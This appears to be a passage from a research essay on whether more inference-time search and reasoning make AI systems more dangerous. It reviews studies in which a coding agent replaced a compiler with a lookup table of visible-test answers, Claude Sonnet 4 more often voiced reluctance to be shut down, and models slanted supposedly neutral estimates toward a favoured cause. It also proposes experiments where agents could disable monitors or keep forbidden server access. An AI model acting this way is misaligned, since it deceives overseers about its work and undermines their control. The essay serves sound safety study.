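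Khattar and colleagues found more direct evidence in individual decisions saved from the tests with position errors. They considered only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. The highest-scoring of these was actually unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. Some of that increase may have come from a change in which decisions they counted. With 5 candidates, they excluded 268 decisions, which may have been unusually difficult, because no movement looked safe. With 75, they excluded none.

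Giving some probability to lower-scoring movements helped in some conditions. When the simulated arm was too responsive, this raised the rate of safe completion with 75 candidates from 47.8% to 52.2% and reduced violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. No single setting worked best for every kind of error.

### Programs that pass the visible tests

Coding agents search in a less regular way, by revising a program, running tests and deciding which version to develop further. *SpecBench* measures how far this kind of search produces programs that only appear to work. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees a written specification and tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests combine the same features in ways the specification requires.

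For a database, one visible test might check whether the program can join two tables, and another whether it can group the results. A hidden test would check both in one query. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

The experimenters ran several coding agents with three search strategies. AIDE builds a tree of versions and expands the one with the highest visible score. Linear repeatedly revises a single version and returns the last one. Autoresearch also revises one version at a time but keeps the one with the highest visible score. Nearly all the agents eventually passed almost every visible test, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely.

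Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. These results compare tasks of different sizes, so they don't show whether the gap grows when an agent searches longer on the same task.

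Stronger models had smaller gaps, mainly because they passed more hidden tests. They therefore showed less exploitation here, although even the strongest still had a gap.

One C compiler task shows how search can replace a real solution with one that exploits the visible tests. During an AIDE run, the Codex agent wrote a 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the correct results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The resulting program recognized each visible test and returned its stored result, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

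If the search had stopped before the agent wrote the lookup table, it would have returned a much better compiler. However, one case doesn't show what longer searches usually do. Across the benchmark, the typical gap never disappeared as agents took more steps, and it grew late in the search for Codex and Claude Code. The worst gaps often grew too. With Autoresearch, the typical gap changed less over time.

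No strategy was consistently the safest. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three strategies. Codex got its highest hidden score with AIDE, but OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest gap with it. The number of steps an agent took, or the strategy it used, would therefore poorly predict the gap alone.

Deliberate tricks such as the lookup table were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but couldn't share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. This gap may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than exploitation. The measure also misses some failures, since a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero.

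Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap for a SQL database from 35 points to 9 but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler. A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed 97.8% of visible tests and 83.3% of hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Its developers had tested it only on valid programs, and most of its failures came from accepting invalid ones.

An appendix to *SpecBench* reports a more direct measurement of longer search, from the same team's earlier study of GPU kernels. The agents could see how fast each kernel ran on its own, while the experimenters also checked whether it sped up the training of a full model. The share of tasks with a faster kernel exceeded the share with faster training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100 steps.

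Some of that growth may not be exploitation. A task can't count as a hack until the agent finds a kernel that appears faster, and longer searches find more of those. A kernel may also be genuinely faster without measurably speeding up training, if training spends little time on that operation. The result shows that later gains in the visible score were less likely to carry over to real use, but it doesn't show that agents cheated in more than half of the tasks.

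The team also tried prompting agents to look for signs of reward hacking whenever the visible score improved. With this prompt, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm-design problems.

### An experiment to separate lost quality from danger

With the score and search method fixed, more search often leads to more exploitation, but how fast exploitation grows depends on the evaluator. Most measurements concern lost quality, not goal-directed danger. The tests with safety filters and robots come closer to measuring danger because they count harmful text and unsafe movements, but a robot that touches someone's hand because its simulator was wrong isn't pursuing an outcome people don't want.

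An experiment could measure quality and danger separately by giving the same agent different scores. The agent would write software in a sealed environment that also contained a monitor it could switch off and an administrator account that gave access to more computers. The instructions would forbid it to touch either. Experimenters would run the base policy 10,000 times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment, and then use three scores to select among the finished runs:

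- A length score would reward passing visible tests and writing a long report. Its error would be harmless, since long reports give the agent no additional power.
- A speed score would reward passing visible tests quickly, without checking whose computers the agent used. Taking over the account would therefore raise the score.
- An accurate score would measure the quality of the finished software exactly, but it would ignore how the agent produced it.

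The experimenters could use the same 10,000 runs to calculate the average result of keeping the best of 1, 8, 64 or 512 runs under each score. They would record the software's quality and, separately, how often the selected run had used the account or switched off the monitor.

If the objection about targets is right, selecting by the length score should reduce quality without making forbidden actions more common, while selecting by the speed score should make them more common. The accurate score should always improve quality, but it might also favour forbidden actions if additional computers helped the agent write better software. In that case, a curve of quality against n would look reassuring while the danger grew. If forbidden actions became more common under all three scores, including the length score, which gives them no advantage, the magnitude view would be much better supported.

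The experimenters should also count forbidden actions in the runs that the program discards. If the agent switches off the monitor in 0.1% of runs, a batch of 512 includes at least one such run about 40% of the time, whichever run the program keeps. Discarding bad candidates may be enough when they are only text answers, but an agent acting in the real world may have already done the damage.

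## Whether more computation makes a model pursue goals more consistently

Goal-directed danger depends partly on how consistently a system pursues an outcome, because gathering resources or resisting correction usually takes many steps that serve the same end. An agent that protects its access to a server in one run and gives it up in the next isn't reliably working toward anything. Evidence that extra computation at inference time makes models more consistent would support the magnitude view.

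Most of the evidence concerns how long a model reasons before it answers, which differs from bits of selection and KL divergence. A single answer involves zero bits of selection, however long the reasoning behind it. Results about reasoning length are therefore relevant to the magnitude view only if long reasoning works somewhat like selection, for example because the model considers many plans and drops most of them.

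### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by pursuing the wrong thing consistently or by behaving erratically. They put the same question to a model many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all the error comes from scatter.

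For programming tasks, the researchers recorded a 1 for each unit test that an agent's code passed and a 0 for each one it failed, then measured error as the average squared distance from a score of all ones. Error-incoherence is the share of that error that comes from variance. Suppose two agents each pass half of ten tests on average. The first always passes the same five, so its error is 0.5, its variance is zero, and its error-incoherence is 0. The second passes each test half the time, so its error is also 0.5, but half of that is variance, which makes its error-incoherence 0.5.

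In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. They used tasks that included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about safety-related behaviour such as accepting shutdown. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question.

When the researchers grouped questions by average reasoning length, errors were less consistent on the questions that took longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers then compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. For software repairs, they split attempts at the median number of actions. The longer attempts had much less consistent errors, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

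They also trained small models to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each predicted step became the starting point for the next, and error-incoherence rose with the number of steps. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

### Why a larger budget can have the opposite effect

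The same study found that asking a model to reason for longer improved its accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the earlier result, which compared runs under a fixed budget, where a run may be long because the model keeps changing its answer. Similarly, the students who spend longest on an exam question may give the most scattered answers, but giving every student more time could still help them check their work. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct mistakes, but companies don't publish how the budgets work.

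A developer can set the budget but can't directly control how long a particular run naturally takes, so the budget results are better evidence about the effect of adding computation. They suggest that more computation makes errors less frequent and slightly more consistent.

Averaging several answers, known as *ensembling*, had a clearer effect. The researchers drew 320 answers from o4-mini for each science question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias didn't change. If squared bias is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, for example, variance makes up 75% of the error. Averaging eight answers cuts the variance to 0.0375, which is 27% of a much smaller total error, so most of the remaining error is systematic. Agents can rarely use this method because they can't undo their actions and average the results.

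Best-of-n can also create a systematic error. Suppose a model samples uniformly from four answers, three of them wrong. If a proxy always scores one of the wrong answers highest, best-of-8 returns that answer 90% of the time. Three bits of selection have turned scattered errors into an almost constant one, and the consistency comes entirely from the proxy. A system can therefore behave consistently even when the model inside it is erratic.

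Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their tasks were close to what people intended, but worry that bias would come to dominate where the training objective is wrong. Their results therefore give little reassurance about heavy search with a faulty score.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of an unintended goal. RobertM, a writer on LessWrong, disputed this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. One objection is that the paper's measure of incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't reflect the size of the errors. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent, but that doesn't show it can't pursue a harmful goal. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly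 coherent.

One member of the team replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, another member, apologized for a hastily written blog post but defended the research, arguing that a model with a hidden goal would consistently produce an outcome people didn't want, which would count as bias. But as RobertM had pointed out, such a model could look erratic and friendly while researchers were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein's defence therefore works only if the tests include a situation in which the model would act on its hidden goal.

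A commenter offered a more modest defence. If AI systems keep their abilities in new situations better than they keep the intended goals, their failures should be consistent, because they would be competently pursuing the wrong goal. Mostly inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against that pattern, though the commenter called this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems.

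Another commenter pointed out that good play sometimes requires randomness. An ideal rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move at random a third of the time, so its play could look erratic under a measure based on its moves. Likewise, an agent might keep its access to a server by a different method in every run. It would then seem inconsistent if the tester recorded its methods rather than whether it kept access.

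The comparison within each question has a separate weakness. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can plausibly support more of the possible answers to a question than a short one can. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the questions, whatever model was answering. The correlation between length and variety would therefore be weak evidence about whether models lose track of their goals as they reason.

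### Statements about being switched off

Longer reasoning can also move answers in a particular direction. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) varied models' reasoning budgets and asked them multiple-choice questions about their own survival. In one question, developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, and the model is asked whether it is okay with that.

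The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as the reasoning budget grew. With little reasoning, the answers tended to discuss shutdown in practical terms or deny that the model had any preference. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, they more often described a reluctance to stop interacting with people, though they also questioned whether that preference was genuine or simulated.

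The model made these statements with no server to protect and no way to prevent the shutdown, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have tried to prevent one. Other models didn't follow the same pattern. OpenAI's o3 accepted shutdown slightly more often with longer reasoning (76%, up from 72%), and DeepSeek R1 stayed at about 71% to 72%. Results on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

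The drop to 47% also doesn't show that Sonnet 4 became more consistent. If it had a 47% chance of accepting shutdown on every question, two answers to the same question would agree only about half the time. If it always accepted on 47% of the questions and always refused on the rest, they would agree every time. Hägele and colleagues give an example closer to the first case. When asked a question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample.

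An experiment on predicting grades provides clearer evidence of a systematic shift. Claude Opus 4 had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, but as the reasoning budget grew, the model relied less on them and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions became less accurate. Adding a few examples of real students largely corrected this, so more reasoning was harmful mainly when the model had no data to check its assumptions against.

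### Estimates that favour a good cause

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' values influence answers that are supposed to be neutral. It asked models for accurate estimates of obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompts also said that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise, or the reverse. The threshold was the model's median estimate when no donation was mentioned, so an unbiased model would send the donation to the good cause half the time.

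With p as the share of estimates on the favoured side, the measure of bias was

bias = 2(p − 0.5).

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning about 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored lowest among the frontier models, at 0.16, or 58% of estimates.

In most models, longer reasoning went with less bias. Betley and colleagues warn against concluding that the reasoning reduced the bias, because models tended to reason for longer when their first estimate fell on the unfavoured side. Suppose half of a model's first estimates land on the favoured side, and the model keeps those. It reasons further about the rest and revises them, and half of the revised estimates end up on the favoured side. The short answers then have a bias of 1 and the long answers a bias of 0, so longer reasoning appears to reduce bias. But the first estimates had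 no bias overall, and the extra reasoning gave the final ones a bias of 0.5.

Some of the models' reasoning fits this explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to raise its estimates when a high answer helped the good cause and lower them when a low answer did, even while stating that it was being impartial. However, Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning settings. That comparison avoids the problem of models choosing when to stop, and suggests that allowing more reasoning can reduce bias even if individual revisions tend to favour the good cause.

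Revising an estimate until it lands on the preferred side is a small search inside a single answer, and it adds no bits of selection. If we count only which side of the threshold the answer falls on, going from 50% to 90% on the preferred side is a divergence of just 0.37 nats from the same model without the bet. So a model can favour an outcome quite consistently when both selection and divergence are low. Betley and colleagues don't claim that the models pursue these values in other settings, and influencing an estimate is much easier than carrying out a long plan.

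### How well a goal predicts behaviour

A system can behave consistently without pursuing a goal, as a stopped clock does. MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal. They call this measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

The calculation starts with a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every level of success the system could achieve, it finds the policy that reaches that level while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. This avoids assuming that only perfect agents have goals. When there is a single decision, each of these policies gives an action a probability proportional to

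exp(β × expected utility of the action),

where β represents competence. At β = 0 the policy acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The measure uses the β that best predicts what the system actually does:

goal-directedness = average of [ln(probability under the goal model) − ln(probability under random choice)].

If there are several decisions, the terms for each are added together.

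In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal model also gives that move a probability of 0.8. The model's average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

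The definition can be rearranged to show how it relates to KL divergence:

goal-directedness = (KL from random behaviour) − (KL from the best goal model).

The score is therefore the part of a system's divergence from random behaviour that the goal explains. A mouse that always turns right diverges from random behaviour by 0.69 nats, as much as one that always finds the cheese. But it reaches the cheese only half the time, so the goal explains none of its behaviour and the mouse scores zero. Divergence here is measured from random action, whereas developers usually measure a language model's divergence from its base policy.

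The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four, and the score of the best policy fell. Reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. They also proved that if an agent can affect the state of the world next week only through its state tomorrow, the agent must be at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. Testers might therefore find signs of a long-term goal without waiting for the agent to achieve it.

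### A greeting and a server

A program can select strongly among its options and still have no goal-directedness toward a particular goal. Suppose a program scores all 1,024 greetings on a list and returns the shortest. That is 10 bits of selection, or a divergence of ln 1,024 = 6.93 nats from a random pick. The goal of returning a short greeting predicts the program's choice perfectly, so its goal-directedness toward short greetings is also 6.93 nats. Its goal-directedness toward keeping access to a server is zero, because no greeting affects that access.

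Now suppose an agent drafts two plans for a software project and carries out the better one, which is one bit of selection. During the work, it faces 20 separate choices between renewing its access to a server and letting that access lapse. Whichever plan it follows, it renews 95% of the time. If utility is the number of renewals, each choice adds

ln 2 + 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.495 nats,

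so its goal-directedness toward keeping access is 9.9.

| System | Bits of selection | Goal-directedness toward keeping access, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Program that picks a greeting | 10 | 0 |
| Agent that renews its access | 1 | 9.9 |

Doubling the list of greetings would add one bit of selection, but the program would still score zero in the last column. The agent's high score comes from its behaviour at each choice, and selecting between the two plans didn't affect that behaviour.

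Goal-directedness doesn't measure danger either. The greeting program scores 6.93 toward its harmless goal, about the same as the other agent would score toward keeping access after 14 choices. The score grows with the number of decisions because each one gives the observer more evidence. To compare danger, a tester would have to choose an outcome that matters and compare systems over the same number of similar decisions.

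### Whether anyone can measure a goal

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that measured goal-directedness depends too much on how people model the situation. If the grid contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. If every path leads into a black hole, an observer can't tell whether the mouse wanted to get there. In both cases, the measure can't separate having a goal from having a chance to affect the outcome.

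A score of zero is reasonable in these cases if it means that the behaviour provides no evidence. MacDermott and colleagues interpret their measure this way and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't rule out a goal. This is still a serious limitation for safety testing, because an agent that would seize an account if it had the chance scores zero in an environment with no account to seize.

The critique raises a harder problem about how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or simply food. It might or might not still want the cheese if it had to wait until tomorrow to eat it. Observations in one grid fit all these descriptions, but the descriptions predict different behaviour elsewhere. Similarly, an agent that keeps its server access might be preserving its influence or just trying to avoid an interruption to its work.

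The measure would also be hard to apply in practice to thousands of agents that exchange messages. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the computation needed to work this out grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that almost any fixed behaviour looks fully goal-directed if the tester counts the actions themselves as the goal, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative. They also acknowledge that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. These problems show that no single score is correct for a whole system, but they matter less for a narrow test in which researchers name an outcome in advance, such as keeping access after an instruction to give it up,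 and check whether that outcome predicts behaviour in several environments.

### Measuring selection and goal-directedness together

None of these experiments varied the amount of selection while measuring how consistently a system pursued a dangerous outcome. Tests of longer searches by coding agents mostly measured hacking, and an agent may use a different trick each time.

A joint experiment could use the same kind of sealed software project as the test for separating lost quality from danger, but give the agent server access the task doesn't require. At 20 fixed points, the agent would choose between keeping the access and obeying an instruction to give it up. The action that keeps access would vary between points, so that a habit of always picking the first option wouldn't look like a goal. Experimenters would randomly assign the reasoning budget and keep the best of 1, 8 or 64 complete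 runs. They would select the best runs using several scores, only one of which rewarded keeping access, and calculate goal-directedness per decision for the selected runs.

The experimenters would also need to know whether the agent could keep the access if it tried. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures an agent's abilities and then how fully it uses them. The experimenters could measure this ability in separate trials by asking the agent to keep the access.

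An agent might also disobey because it has forgotten its instruction. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another response on LessWrong, suggests testing this by repeating the relevant information just before the agent decides. If an agent that had been keeping its access then gave it up, the original instruction had probably lost its influence during the long run. Forgetting would be a poor explanation if the agent kept its access even after the reminder.

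As in that test, the magnitude view would gain support if goal-directedness toward keeping access rose with the number of runs under every score, but not if it rose only under the score that rewarded keeping access. If goal-directedness rose with the reasoning budget when the program drew only one run, bits of selection would not account for a source of danger. If disobedience became more common but goal-directedness stayed near zero, extra computation would be causing more accidents without making the agent pursue access more consistently.
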